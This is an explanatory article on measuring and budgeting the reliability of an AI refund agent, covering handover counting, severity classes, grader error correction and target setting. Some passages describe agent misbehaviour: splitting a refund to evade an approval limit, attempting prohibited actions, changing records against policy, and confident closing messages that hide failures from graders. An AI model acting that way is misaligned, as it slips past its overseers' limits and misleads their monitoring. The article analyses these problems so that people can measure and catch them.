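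Handovers to staff have a larger effect on the rate. Suppose that 2,000 of the 19,000 correct outcomes are handovers that the returns policy requires, for example because the item was expensive. The agent completes the other 17,000 correctly by itself, and 1,000 requests fail. Engineers then make the agent more cautious, and it hands over another 5,000 requests, including 800 that it would have got wrong. It now completes 12,800 correctly by itself, and 200 fail.

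| How the retailer counts handovers (invented figures) | Original agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| As successes | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Not at all, leaving them out of the total | 94.4% | 98.5% |
| As failures | 85.0% | 64.0% |
| As successes only if the policy requires them | 95.0% | 74.0% |

Under either of the first two rules, engineers can push the success rate towards 100% by having the agent hand over nearly everything, but the retailer then pays for both the agent and the staff it was meant to relieve. If every handover counts as a failure, engineers have a reason to make the agent guess in cases that need a person.

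The fourth rule is the best of these, but it treats the 800 handovers that prevented errors the same as the 4,200 that only made work for staff. Grouping failures into severity classes by how much harm they do largely solves this. If an unnecessary handover is a minor failure and a wrong payment is a serious one, replacing a wrong payment with a handover counts as an improvement. The retailer should also report the share of requests it hands over. Fngi suggests a separate upper limit on human intervention.

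A handover can also fail even when the agent was right to ask for help, for example if a refund request sits unread in a queue for a week. Hsu and colleagues propose measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge the request and take competent control, how much information reaches that person, and what the agent does in the meantime.

Hsu and colleagues are also suspicious of human approval. Where people must approve each important action, they look at how long reviewers take and how often those reviewers edit or reject a proposal. They also suggest testing whether reviewers notice mistakes by inserting deliberately flawed proposals and blocking them before they take effect. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings indicate. For the retailer, a wrong payment should therefore still count as a failure even if an employee clicked "approve".

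### Partial results, forbidden routes and excessive cost

If a customer returns a kettle and a toaster and the agent refunds only the kettle, the outcome is half right. But an SLI that divides good runs by all runs must count each run as either good or bad. It is simpler to record this run as failed and class the failure as minor than to count items instead of runs. Counting items would also give one customer with ten items as much weight as ten customers with one item each.

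Grafana Labs sets a threshold to turn graded scores into passes and failures. If a grader scores conversations from one to five, for instance, four and above can count as a pass. The choice of threshold can greatly change the pass rate. If 60% of conversations score five and 30% score four, the same agent has a pass rate of 90% with the threshold at four and 60% with it at five.

Sometimes the agent reaches the right result by breaking its rules. Suppose it may refund up to $200 without approval, and it pays a customer who is owed $300 in two payments of $150. The records are correct and the customer is happy. But if the retailer counts this as a success, the agent can keep evading the limit without using any of the error budget, until it splits a refund that nobody was owed.

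Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, an open-source package that gives agents SLOs and error budgets, counts every policy violation against the budget. Hsu and colleagues also count prohibited actions that the agent attempted and the system blocked. A blocked attempt harms no customer, so the retailer can leave it out of the correctness rate. The retailer should still count these attempts, because the block may not work next time.

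Each run needs limits on time and cost. One of Microsoft's example targets is a mean cost below $0.50 per task. If 99 runs cost $0.10 each and one gets stuck in a loop and costs $30, the mean is about $0.40, still within the target. Measuring the share of runs that cost less than $1 would reveal the expensive run, and that share has the form of an SLI. The retailer should keep cost separate from correctness, since the customer with the $30 run may have received the right refund. Lateness does affect the customer, but a very tight time limit would penalise an agent for checking an order twice.

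### The refund agent's severity classes

With these rules, the retailer divides the refund agent's 1,000 failures into four classes. The figures are invented.

| Severity class | Failed runs | Share of all runs | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 20 | 0.1% | The customer gets an error page |
| Minor, reversible error | 729 | 3.645% | The agent declines a valid refund, which staff can still pay |
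| Wrong payment | 250 | 1.25% | The agent refunds an item that the customer kept |
| Disclosure | 1 | 0.005% | The agent sends one customer's data to another |

A single correctness rate gives the disclosure the same weight as a wrong date in a message. Without the disclosure, correctness would have been 95.005% instead of 95%. A single rate also gives engineers with a target to meet a reason to start with the minor errors, because halving those would raise the rate by 1.8 percentage points, while eliminating every wrong payment would raise it by only 1.25.

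The line between minor errors and wrong payments depends mainly on whether the retailer can undo the mistake. Staff can pay a refund that the agent wrongly declined, but they can't easily take money back from a customer's card. If the customer never disputes the declined refund, however, staff may never correct it, so the retailer might reasonably put such cases in a higher class.

Hsu and colleagues also use reversibility, but they grade actions rather than failures. They list twelve classes of action, from reading records to creating new agents or giving them credentials. They grade drafting a text for a person as fully reversible, contacting a customer as hard to reverse, and moving funds as irreversible. The retailer can use such a list to decide where to put controls before anything goes wrong. The list can't replace classes based on harm, because the same action, sending a message to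 a customer, can result in either a misspelt name or a disclosure.

### A complete specification

The retailer can now write the specification for its correctness indicator. The specification sets no target and doesn't define how the retailer will check whether a run met the conditions.

| Item | Rule for the refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Unit | One run, from a customer's refund request to the agent's final answer or handover. A repeat request starts a new run. |
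| Total | All runs that begin within a 28-day rolling window. The only exclusions are the retailer's own test requests. |
| Good run | The order and payment records match the returns policy, the agent follows its operating rules, and its message is accurate and contains nobody else's data. |
| Refusal | Good if the policy rules out the refund and the agent gives the correct reason. |
| Handover | Good if the policy requires it or a tool the agent needs is down, and if staff receive the order number and the reason. Any other handover is a minor error. |
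| Partial result | A failed run, in the class of the part that went wrong. |
| Human approval | Does not turn a wrong result into a good run. |
| Time limit | A run without an answer or handover after ten minutes counts as unanswered, even if an answer comes later. |
| Cost | A separate indicator: the share of runs that cost less than $1. |
| Severity | Each failed run belongs to one class, the gravest that applies. |
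| Evidence | Order records, payment records, messages and the log of tool calls. The agent's own claim of success does not count. |
| Date of judgement | 14 days after the run ends, so that complaints and lost payments can come to light. |
| Review | Every quarter, and whenever the model, the tools or the returns policy changes. |

The rate for each severity class, like correctness, is a share of all 20,000 runs, so the four rates add up to 5%. The 14-day wait delays the final figure, so the retailer will need provisional judgements if it wants to react sooner.

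Google recommends that an SLO document also name its authors, its technical reviewers, and the people who made the business decision. It should explain where the numbers came from, even if somebody made them up, so that later engineers don't mistake a guess for a finding. The triggers for an early review follow Hsu and colleagues, who treat a result as evidence about one deployment, meaning a particular model version with its tools, permissions and environment. If any of these changes materially, the old result may no longer hold.

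### Where published schemes disagree

Four published schemes offer indicators for agents, and they serve different purposes. AgentSLA, which Jouneaux and Cabot published in November 2025, is a language for contracts. The Agent Reliability Profile of Hsu and colleagues, a working draft from September 2026, is a statement a bank could show its board or regulator. Microsoft's package and Grafana's method are for teams that monitor their own agents.

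Jouneaux and Cabot start from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard that divides software quality into nine main characteristics. They add sustainability and properties of an agent's output, such as conciseness and consistency, and extend several existing entries. Autonomy, for example, depends on how much interaction the agent requires from the user. An agreement in their language compares metrics with thresholds and can join several comparisons with "and" or "or". It can also set preconditions for the whole promise, which lets a provider exclude runs that might count against it. If a refund promise applied only when the customer supplied an order number, runs in which the agent failed to ask for one would not be counted.

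Microsoft has seven types of indicator, which don't include a handover rate: task success, tool-call accuracy, latency, cost per task, policy compliance, hallucination rate and the length of the chain when agents delegate to one another. Grafana Labs tells teams to choose the few behaviours that matter for their agent, such as grounding its answers in the information it had, doing what the user asked and avoiding toxic output. Each behaviour gets its own pass rate and can have its own budget, because a blended score would hide a failure in any one of them.

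The schemes also differ in who decides whether a run succeeded. AgentSLA defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions, and Jouneaux and Cabot acknowledge that users can't add their own metrics. The retailer could therefore promise a level of accuracy but couldn't define a correct refund as a metric. In Microsoft's basic example, the developer's code reports each task as a success or a failure, so what counts as success depends on where that code gets its answer. If it relies on the agent's closing message, every silent failure is counted as a success. Grafana's grader also needs careful instructions. If it is instructed to check whether the agent did what the user wanted, it could fail every run in which the agent rightly declined a refund.

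They disagree most sharply over whether good runs can make up for a grave failure. Hsu and colleagues set "floors", conditions that an agent either passes or fails. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no Profile, however good its average performance. In one of their examples, an agent reviews alerts about possible financial crime, and one of its floors is that the reports it drafts contain no invented facts. Microsoft's budget, by contrast, counts a violation as one more failure. However, the company's example target for policy compliance is 100%, and its sample release plan withdraws a new version after a single violation. The refund agent's one disclosure would have very different effects under the two schemes.

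| Scheme | What it assesses | Likely effect of one disclosure in 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Jouneaux and Cabot | Metrics, which can cover a window of time or messages | Lowers an accuracy metric by 0.005 percentage points |
| Hsu and colleagues | One deployment | Ends the claim of reliability, if the Profile prohibits sharing customer data |
| Microsoft | Tasks and other events | Uses 1% of a 0.5% budget, but misses a 100% compliance target |
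| Grafana Labs | A conversation, message or tool call | Lowers the pass rate of a privacy check to 99.995% |

Hsu and colleagues' floor comes closest to how most people would react to the disclosure, but it doesn't help assess the 729 minor errors, for which a rate is the right measure. The retailer needs both measures, and has to decide separately whether its error budget should allow any disclosures.

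There is little evidence so far about how well these schemes work. Jouneaux and Cabot call their quality model only partially validated. They discussed and refined it with partners in a research project, and their software checks whether an agreement is well formed, not whether its metrics detect bad runs. Hsu and colleagues have not yet compiled Profiles for real deployments. They first want to find out whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words.

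Microsoft's package is in public preview. Its 1,257 automated tests check the code, and the example targets look like placeholders, since the limit for hallucinations is 1% in one place and 5% in another. Grafana Labs has the most practical experience. It developed its method while building its own agents, including Grafana Assistant, which went from an internal hackathon project to general release in just over six months, according to the company's *How to build a trust platform for your agent* (2026). But Grafana Labs sells the monitoring product it describes, and its account of its own practice is weaker evidence than a comparison of the graders' verdicts with what happened to users.

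## Measuring correctness with samples and imperfect graders

We know the refund agent produced 980 wrong outcomes only because the example is invented. A real retailer would have 20,000 transcripts and a specification of a good run, but no log entry showing which runs failed to meet it. It would have to estimate the failure rate, either by checking some runs thoroughly or by checking many runs with a tool that makes mistakes.

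### Known answers and second calculations

Data pipelines pose the same problem, because they can finish without an error and still produce wrong values. The phone game has one that turns stored scores into league tables. Google's Workbook describes two ways to measure how often such a pipeline is right. Engineers can feed it inputs whose correct outputs they already know and count the matches. Or they can sample real inputs and work out the correct outputs by a separate method, probably one that takes too much work to use on every input. The game's engineers use the first method, keeping hand-made records in the game's database and checking the results every time the pipeline runs.

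Known-answer tests also work fairly well for agents. The retailer can create test customers with test cards, have one of them return a kettle from an order that also included a toaster, and compare the refund with the correct amount. A program can do the comparison, and the retailer can run the tests before releasing a change. But the agent's randomness makes each test less conclusive than it would be for a pipeline. If the agent mishandles the kettle one time in twenty, there is a 36% chance that twenty attempts will all succeed.

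A bigger problem is that these tests measure the failure rate on test cases, not on customers' requests. Google warns that hand-made data must be representative of real data. The retailer's staff will write tests for situations they have thought of, while real customers send blurry photos and change their minds halfway through. Known-answer tests can catch a change that makes the agent worse, but they can't show how many of the 20,000 requests went wrong.

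The separate calculation uses real requests, and it applies to agents wherever the retailer can state the right answer as a rule. A program can compare each payment with the warehouse's record of returned parcels and recompute the amount from the order. Once written, the program is inexpensive enough to use on all 20,000 runs. It can also use information that the agent didn't have, such as a payment that bounced two days later, but it can't determine whether a photo shows a damaged kettle.

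The calculation also has to be independent of the agent. If the checking program picks the same wrong item from an order as the agent did, it will approve the toaster refund. Google applies this principle to software in *AI in SRE*, requiring strict isolation between the AI agent that writes code and the one that writes the tests or reviews the result.

### Audits, complaints and model graders

Where no rule gives the answer, a human auditor has to read the transcript, the tool calls and the records, and apply the retailer's specification. At ten minutes a run, 1,000 runs take 167 hours, or about a month of one person's time.

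Auditors also miss defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders by chat in *Catching One in Five*. Two people independently reviewed the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

Customer complaints, disputed charges, and refunds that employees pay after the agent declined them all point to probable failures. This evidence costs almost nothing to collect, but it arrives late. The retailer also can't use it to calculate a failure rate, because it doesn't know what share of failures leads to a complaint. For wrong payments in the customer's favour, that share is probably close to zero.

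Asking for ratings may not help either. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 simulated customer-service conversations without knowing how they had turned out. Of the conversations the panel rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed the customer's task, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so the ratings didn't predict success. However, these raters were reading other people's conversations, whereas a real customer will eventually notice a failure, such as money that hasn't arrived.

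Complaints are more useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody was looking for. Google's Detectr system groups reports from customer support, forums and social media to find outages that ordinary monitoring has missed.

A model grader costs a few cents and takes a few seconds per run, so the retailer can afford to grade every run. But the grader makes mistakes, and the retailer has to find out how often.

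| Method | Main cost | Delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer tests | Writing and updating the cases | None | Situations that nobody thought of |
| Record checks by a program | Writing the rules | Until the records are complete | Anything that no rule covers |
| Human audit | Staff time for each run | Days or weeks | Rare failures, and defects the auditor overlooks |
| Complaints and reversals | Almost none | Days to months | Errors that benefit the customer |
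| Model grader | Cents per run, plus human labels to check it | Seconds | Failures that look like successes in the transcript |

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose the retailer's grader flags 90% of failed runs (its detection rate) and 5% of good runs (its false-alarm rate), both invented figures. For simplicity, the failed runs include the 20 unanswered requests. The grader flags 900 of the 1,000 failed runs and 950 of the 19,000 good ones, for a total of 1,850, or 9.25% of all runs. A manager who took this for the failure rate would think the agent fails nearly twice as often as it does, since the true rate is 5%. More than half the flags are false alarms because there are so many more good runs than failed ones.

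The retailer can work backwards from the flags to the failures. Every flag is either a detected failure or a false alarm, so:

flagged rate = detection rate × true failure rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true failure rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true failure rate gives:

flagged rate − false-alarm rate = (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × true failure rate

Dividing both sides by the difference between the grader's two rates gives the correction:

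true failure rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the refund agent, this is (9.25% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 4.25% ÷ 85%, which is 5%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for model graders. The correction works only if the grader does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the grader flags good and bad runs equally often, the formula divides by zero. If the two rates are close, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes.

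The correction also fails when the grader flags nothing. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering agent, the automatic check reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With a flagged rate of zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem mostly to how the company had connected its software. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check that decided whether a conversation had failed didn't use the grader's notes or scores. It was based only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules.

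### How many runs to check

A sample gives only a range for the failure rate. If the retailer grades 1,000 runs chosen at random, the standard error of the flagged rate is √(0.0925 × 0.9075 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.92 percentage points. The correction divides this by 0.85, giving about 1.08 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 2.9% to 7.1%. If the retailer tolerates a failure rate of up to 4%, it can't tell from this sample whether the agent is within the limit.

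Grading all 20,000 runs narrows the interval to between about 4.5% and 5.5%, clearly above 4%. Some uncertainty remains because the calculation treats the month's runs as a sample of how the agent behaves in general.

Both intervals assume that the retailer knows the grader's error rates exactly. In practice, it has to estimate them from runs that people have labelled as good or bad. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes this uncertainty. Written for a failure rate, it is:

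variance = [F(1 − F)/n + R²D(1 − D)/b + (1 − R)²A(1 − A)/g] ÷ (D − A)²

F is the fraction of the n graded runs that were flagged, and R is the true failure rate. D is the detection rate, measured on b bad runs, and A is the false-alarm rate, measured on g good runs.

Suppose the retailer has people label 100 bad runs and 100 good ones, and then grades all 20,000. The interval is now 0.2% to 9.8%, too wide to be useful. Nearly all of the added width comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate. Since 95% of the runs are good, an error of one percentage point in that rate moves the estimate by about 1.1 points, compared with only 0.06 points for the same error in the detection rate. The retailer should therefore label mostly good runs, about seven for every bad one under the rule that Lee and colleagues propose.

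The same labels could also serve as an audit without a grader. The table compares the options, assuming the human labels are always right.

| What the retailer does | 95% interval when the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|
| Grades 1,000 runs, with known error rates | 2.9% to 7.1% |
| Grades 20,000 runs, with known error rates | 4.5% to 5.5% |
| Grades 20,000 runs, with error rates from 100 bad and 100 good runs | 0.2% to 9.8% |
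| Grades 20,000 runs, with error rates from 1,000 labelled runs chosen at random | 3.3% to 6.7% |
| Has people audit 1,000 runs chosen at random, with no grader | 3.6% to 6.4% |
| Has people audit 500 flagged runs and 500 unflagged runs | 4.3% to 5.7% |

With 1,000 human labels, the plain audit gives a narrower interval than the corrected grader. The refund agent's grader would need a false-alarm rate of about 3% or less to give the narrower interval, according to a condition that Lee and colleagues derived. They also tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than any of them. On an easier benchmark, a small grader did better than human labels alone.

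In the last row of the table, the retailer uses the grader to choose which runs people should read. About 49% of the flagged runs are real failures, compared with 0.55% of the rest. An audit of 500 runs from each group would find about 243 failures among the flagged runs and three among the others. Multiplying each group's failure rate by its size gives about 900 failures among the flagged runs and 100 among the rest, or 5% of all runs. The retailer doesn't need to know the grader's error rates to calculate this. The upper limit of the interval is rough, though, because the audit would find only about three failures among the unflagged runs, and each stands for 36 others.

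This works only if the retailer picks runs at random within each group. If auditors choose the runs that look interesting, the weights are no longer valid. The gain also depends on a good grader. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared versions of coding agents using 80 labelled tasks. The best way of adding a grader's verdicts narrowed the interval by only about 5%. Concentrating the labels on tasks where the grader's verdicts on the two versions differed didn't narrow it at all.

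These samples provide little information about the rarest failures. A random sample of 1,000 runs has only a 5% chance of including the refund agent's one disclosure.

### How accurate graders are on agent runs

The invented grader is better than most graders that researchers have tested on customer-service agents. Li tested four current graders on 1,240 airline and retail conversations, using the final state of the database to decide which had succeeded. The agents were older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5 mini caught 43% of the failed conversations and wrongly rejected 19% of the successful ones. GPT-6 Sol caught 93% of the failures but rejected 79% of the successes. Claude Opus 5.5 missed roughly a quarter of the failures and rejected about the same share of the successes.

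With GPT-5 mini's error rates, the retailer would flag about 20% of its runs. Even if it graded all 20,000 runs and knew those error rates exactly, its interval would be about 2.7% to 7.3%, slightly wider than the interval from grading only 1,000 runs with the invented grader.

Some of GPT-6 Sol's strictness came from a different definition of success. The benchmark's policy forbids an agent to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, but the database check doesn't test for this. Claude broke the rule in every conversation, and GPT-6 Sol cited it in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. The grader ranked GPT-4o well above Claude in retail, although GPT-4o had completed fewer tasks. A retailer that requires agents to follow their rules might agree with the grader in some of these cases. It needs to define success before it measures a grader's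 error rate, or it will count disagreements about the definition as mistakes.

A grader can be very consistent and still be wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found that, in 2,160 airline and retail runs, a grader gave the same verdict twice 98.2% of the time but agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of runs. Human reviewers had confirmed 11 runs in which the agent changed a record against policy, for example by cancelling a reservation it should have left alone. The grader passed at least 10 of them, and a stronger grader passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger grader caught all 11, but it then also failed most of the correct runs.

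A simple rule with no AI model also caught all 11. It compared whether the task required a database change with whether one had occurred. Im could tell whether a change was required from the benchmark's answer key, which a live service doesn't have. But the retailer could get something similar from its parcel records, since a refund usually requires a returned item.

Advani found that graders made such mistakes partly because they treated a confident closing message as evidence of success. The study tested five graders, most of them now old, with several prompts, and measured how often each rated a random silent failure as more suspicious than a random success. Guessing would score 0.5, and no grader scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification.

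When each method could send 10% of runs to human reviewers, a simple classifier that used only word patterns found 72% of the silent failures, while the best grader found 13%. Half of the runs it flagged were false alarms, and it lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The classifier could help the retailer choose runs to audit, but only after people had labelled some refund runs to train it.

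Graders of web and phone agents have done somewhat better. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 graders against expert labels for 1,302 runs by web agents. At least 30% of the runs that each grader passed had actually failed. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used 931 runs by phone agents. The best grader was right 90.9% of the time, while pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time.

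That sounds close to human performance, but about half of those phone runs had failed. Only 5% of the refund agent's runs fail, so a grader that passed every run would be 95% accurate and catch no failures. The retailer should ask for a grader's detection and false-alarm rates separately and ignore its overall accuracy.

Graders seem to do best when they answer narrow questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a grader and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria across 100 phone-agent runs. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports similarly strong agreement on whether agents had reached subgoals, although one of its tests covered only 42 subgoals in airline conversations. The refund agent's grader should therefore answer questions such as "Does the refunded item match the returned item?" instead of giving one verdict on the whole run.

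The list of questions has to cover the failures that matter. The ordering agent's grader could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. It wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts, and 113 of those conversations lost marks for brand voice.

The grader also needs the evidence to answer the questions it is given. Bodhwani and colleagues compared a grader that saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls with one that saw only the conversation. Overall, 40.2% of the runs had failed. Of the runs that the better-informed grader approved, 20.0% had failed, compared with 32.7% of those the other grader approved.

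### When the agent and the grader share errors

The correction formula assumes that a grader's error rates stay the same across agents. Li's largest test suggests that they often don't. Three graders assessed code written by 35 agents for the same 250 tasks, and automated tests determined which solutions worked. The graders accepted a larger share of the failed solutions from more capable agents. On comparable tasks, the rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the weaker half. The agents also differed in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that capability caused the difference, though it would make sense for a stronger agent's mistakes to be harder to spot.

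This could mislead the retailer after an upgrade. Suppose a new model also fails in 5% of runs, but its failures are more convincing, so the grader's detection rate drops from 90% to 70%. The grader now flags 8.25% of runs. If the retailer still uses the old detection rate, the formula gives a failure rate of 3.8%, and the agent appears to meet a 4% limit although it still fails in 5% of runs.

When Li used error rates from an old version to correct the scores of a new one, the average error in comparisons between the two rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Leaving the scores uncorrected would have been better in 59 of 60 cases. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically and recommends auditing a random sample of the new agent's own runs. The retailer should run this audit whenever it changes the model.

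Using a grader from a different developer may reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Bodhwani and colleagues found that graders favoured agents from their own model family by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. Li's results were mixed, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5 mini were both more lenient towards Claude's failures than towards GPT-4o's.

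Adding a second grader helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two graders each miss 10% of failures, both will miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but could miss nearly 10% if they tend to miss the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of grading model. In Li's customer-service test, combining four graders improved the results because some were too strict and others too lenient. It helped much less for the coding agents, whose graders mostly erred in the same direction. The retailer can find out whether its two graders make the same mistakes only by comparing both with human labels.

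### Google's bronze, silver and gold data

Google combines several of these methods to evaluate the AI agents that help run its own systems. *AI in SRE* describes three grades of evaluation data. Human experts verify the gold labels. Software produces the silver labels, which Google calibrates against the gold ones and requires to meet a minimum quality. Software also produces the bronze labels, using rules of thumb. To keep the gold set varied, Google draws incidents for human review from different groups, much as the retailer would audit both flagged and unflagged runs.

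For the refund agent, bronze labels might come from keywords in the closing message, silver labels from a calibrated grader, and gold labels from auditors. The retailer could use bronze labels to choose runs for review, but shouldn't calculate its failure rate from them.

Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent real incidents. A model grades the agent's reasoning, investigation and tool use, and a program checks that the final action exactly matches the gold answer. If the right response is to roll back a particular version of a particular program, the agent must name both the program and the version. A general suggestion to "roll back" counts as wrong. An equivalent check for a refund would require the right order, item, amount and card.

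Exact matching can be too strict when a task has more than one right answer. The rule-based checks that Lù and colleagues examined missed 44% of the runs that experts considered successful. If the returns policy lets a customer choose between a card refund and store credit, the gold answer has to allow both.

Google collects many of its gold labels during incidents. When an engineer reports that the problem is under control, the system suggests a description of what fixed it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. This saves a lot of work, though a busy engineer may accept a description that is only roughly right. The paper gives no error rates for any of the three grades.

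The retailer could do the same by asking employees what the agent should have done whenever they correct a refund. These labels would take little effort to collect, but they would come only from runs where somebody had already noticed a problem, so the retailer would still need a random audit to estimate its failure rate.

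## Setting the target and sharing out the budget

After a careful audit, the retailer knows that roughly 5% of the refund agent's runs fail. It still has to decide whether that is too many. It can start from what the agent achieves now, from how well the staff or software did the job before, or from what each failure costs.

### Present performance as a starting point

The easiest target to set is the agent's current performance. Google advised against this in its 2016 book because it can commit a team to a stricter target than anyone needs. The Workbook, however, accepts current performance as a first guess if a team has no other information and has a good process for revising the number. The phone game's engineers round their measurements to slightly looser limits. For example, nine in ten requests finish within 432 milliseconds, so they propose a limit of 450. A service always meets such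 a starter SLO over the weeks used to set it, but the team can still look for single days when it fell short and investigate them.

A starter SLO for the refund agent would be 95%, and the danger here is that this is too loose. It would allow 1,000 failures per window, including about 250 wrong payments if the mix of failures stays the same, and a team within its budget has little reason to reduce them. After a year, people may have forgotten that 95% was only what the agent achieved in its first month.

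Google suggests an aspirational SLO for a team that needs a tighter target but can't meet it yet. The team measures it alongside the current SLO, and the error budget policy states that missing it requires no action, so the team isn't in a permanent state of emergency. But this also removes any obligation to improve, so the retailer should set a date on which the aspirational target replaces the current one. Google recommends frequent reviews at first, perhaps every month.

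Customer satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the retailer's SLO is too strict, because customers who receive refunds they aren't owed are happy too. In its advice on reviews, the Workbook suggests loosening the SLO in most cases when a service misses it but customers are happy, which would mislead the retailer.

### The process that the agent replaces

When the cost of failures is unclear, Google suggests using the background error rate of internet providers as a benchmark. For refunds, the closest equivalent is the error rate of the employees who used to handle them. If an audit found that they got a hypothetical 3% of refunds wrong, 97% accuracy would seem a natural target for the agent.

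The comparison is fair only if the auditors apply the same specification to the same kinds of requests. Once the agent is running, employees mostly see the difficult cases that it hands over, so their error rate will probably rise even if they work as well as before. The retailer should measure their error rate before the launch, or send them a random sample of all requests afterwards. If the agent replaces software, such as a web form with fixed rules, the comparison also has to include the requests that the form couldn't handle.

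Whether an agent is worth having depends on the kinds of mistakes it makes as well as how many. An agent that makes more mistakes than the staff may still be worth having if the mistakes are cheap to correct, while one that makes fewer may not be if most of them are wrong payments.

### What failures cost

The retailer estimates a value for each outcome. All the figures are invented. The table leaves out the one disclosure because it has no sensible price per run.

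| Outcome | Runs | Value of each | Total per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19,000 | $4 saved | $76,000 |
| No answer | 20 | $1 lost | −$20 |
| Minor, reversible error | 729 | $2 lost | −$1,458 |
| Wrong payment | 250 | $40 lost | −$10,000 |
| All | 19,999 | | $64,522 |

The $4 is the average value of the staff time that a correct run saves. The average includes the handovers that the returns policy requires, which save less. The 999 failures cost $11,478, or $11.49 each on average. Wrong payments make up a quarter of the failures and 87% of the cost.

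The agent breaks even when its savings equal its losses. If f is the failure rate:

$4 × (1 − f) = $11.49 × f

f = 4 ÷ (4 + 11.49) = 25.8%

So the agent would break even if it failed in about 26% of runs. The retailer should switch it off at that rate, but the rate is a poor target because more than 5,000 requests per window would go wrong, including nearly 1,300 wrong payments at the present mix, and the retailer would gain nothing.

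The calculation also leaves out costs that other people bear. A wrongly declined refund costs the retailer $2, but the customer is out the price of a kettle until somebody corrects the mistake. The $2 doesn't include the business the retailer will lose when some of those customers shop elsewhere.

Break-even is also sensitive to the guesses behind it. If a wrong payment costs $80 instead of $40, the average failure costs $21.50 and break-even falls to about 16%. The formula also assumes that the staff make no mistakes. If they get 3% of cases wrong, at the same average cost, break-even rises to about 28%.

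### From break-even to 96%

The retailer does better to ask what the next improvement is worth. It gains $15.49 each time a failure becomes a correct run, because it avoids a loss of $11.49 and saves $4. Moving from 95% to 96% correct turns 200 failures into correct runs, which is worth about $3,100 per window, or about $40,000 a year.

The extra nine in Google's $1 million example was worth only $900 because it improved availability by just 0.09 percentage points. A full point would be worth $10,000, or 1% of the revenue. For the refund agent, a point is worth nearly 4% of the $80,000 it could save at most per window. The share is larger for the agent because a failed refund loses the saving and also does damage, while a failed request in Google's example loses only its own revenue.

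Suppose reaching 96% would cost $2,000 per window in engineering and extra checks, and going from 96% to 97% would cost another $5,000 (both figures are invented). Each point is worth $3,100, so the retailer should set the SLO at 96% for now. That gives an error budget of 4% of 20,000 runs, or 800 failures.

The agent currently fails 1,000 times per window, 200 more than the budget allows. Under Google's advice, 96% should stay an aspirational target unless the retailer can reach it soon. The retailer adopts it at once because it has identified specific fixes, such as a program that checks each refund against the warehouse's parcel records before issuing it. Without such fixes, it would do better to keep 95% as the SLO and set a date for reaching 96%.

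The retailer must also be able to tell whether it is meeting the target. Its best audit, of 500 flagged and 500 unflagged runs, gave an interval of 4.3% to 5.7% for the failure rate. That interval is narrow enough to distinguish 5% from 4%, but not from 4.5%, so the retailer couldn't have enforced a target of 95.5%.

The $3,100 figure applies if the mix of failures stays the same. Turning 200 minor errors into correct runs would also raise correctness to 96%, but would be worth only $1,200. Doing the same for 200 wrong payments would be worth $8,800. A budget of 800 failures could cost $1,600 if they were all minor errors or $32,000 if they were all wrong payments. The retailer therefore needs a separate limit on wrong payments within the 800, which would be 200 at the present mix.

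### Dividing the budget among steps

The success rates of independent steps multiply, as they do for tool calls, so a target for whole runs implies a stricter one for each step. With n equally reliable steps:

required success rate per step = target^(1/n)

For the refund agent's four steps, this gives 99.0% each. To reach 96% overall, an agent with ten steps would need 99.6% per step, and one with a hundred would need 99.96%.

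Dividing the error budget gives nearly the same answer with less work, since 4% shared among ten steps is 0.4% each. It also works when the errors aren't independent, because the share of runs with at least one error can never exceed the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of the ten steps fails in 0.4% of runs, at least 96% of runs will have no errors.

Equal shares rarely make sense, though. Looking up an order by its number is easy, and judging from a photo whether a kettle arrived damaged is hard. Perfecting the lookup would be wasted effort while the photo step uses the whole budget. The retailer also has to measure each step on correct input. If the agent looks up the wrong order, everything after that will be wrong too, but the failure should count only once, against the lookup.

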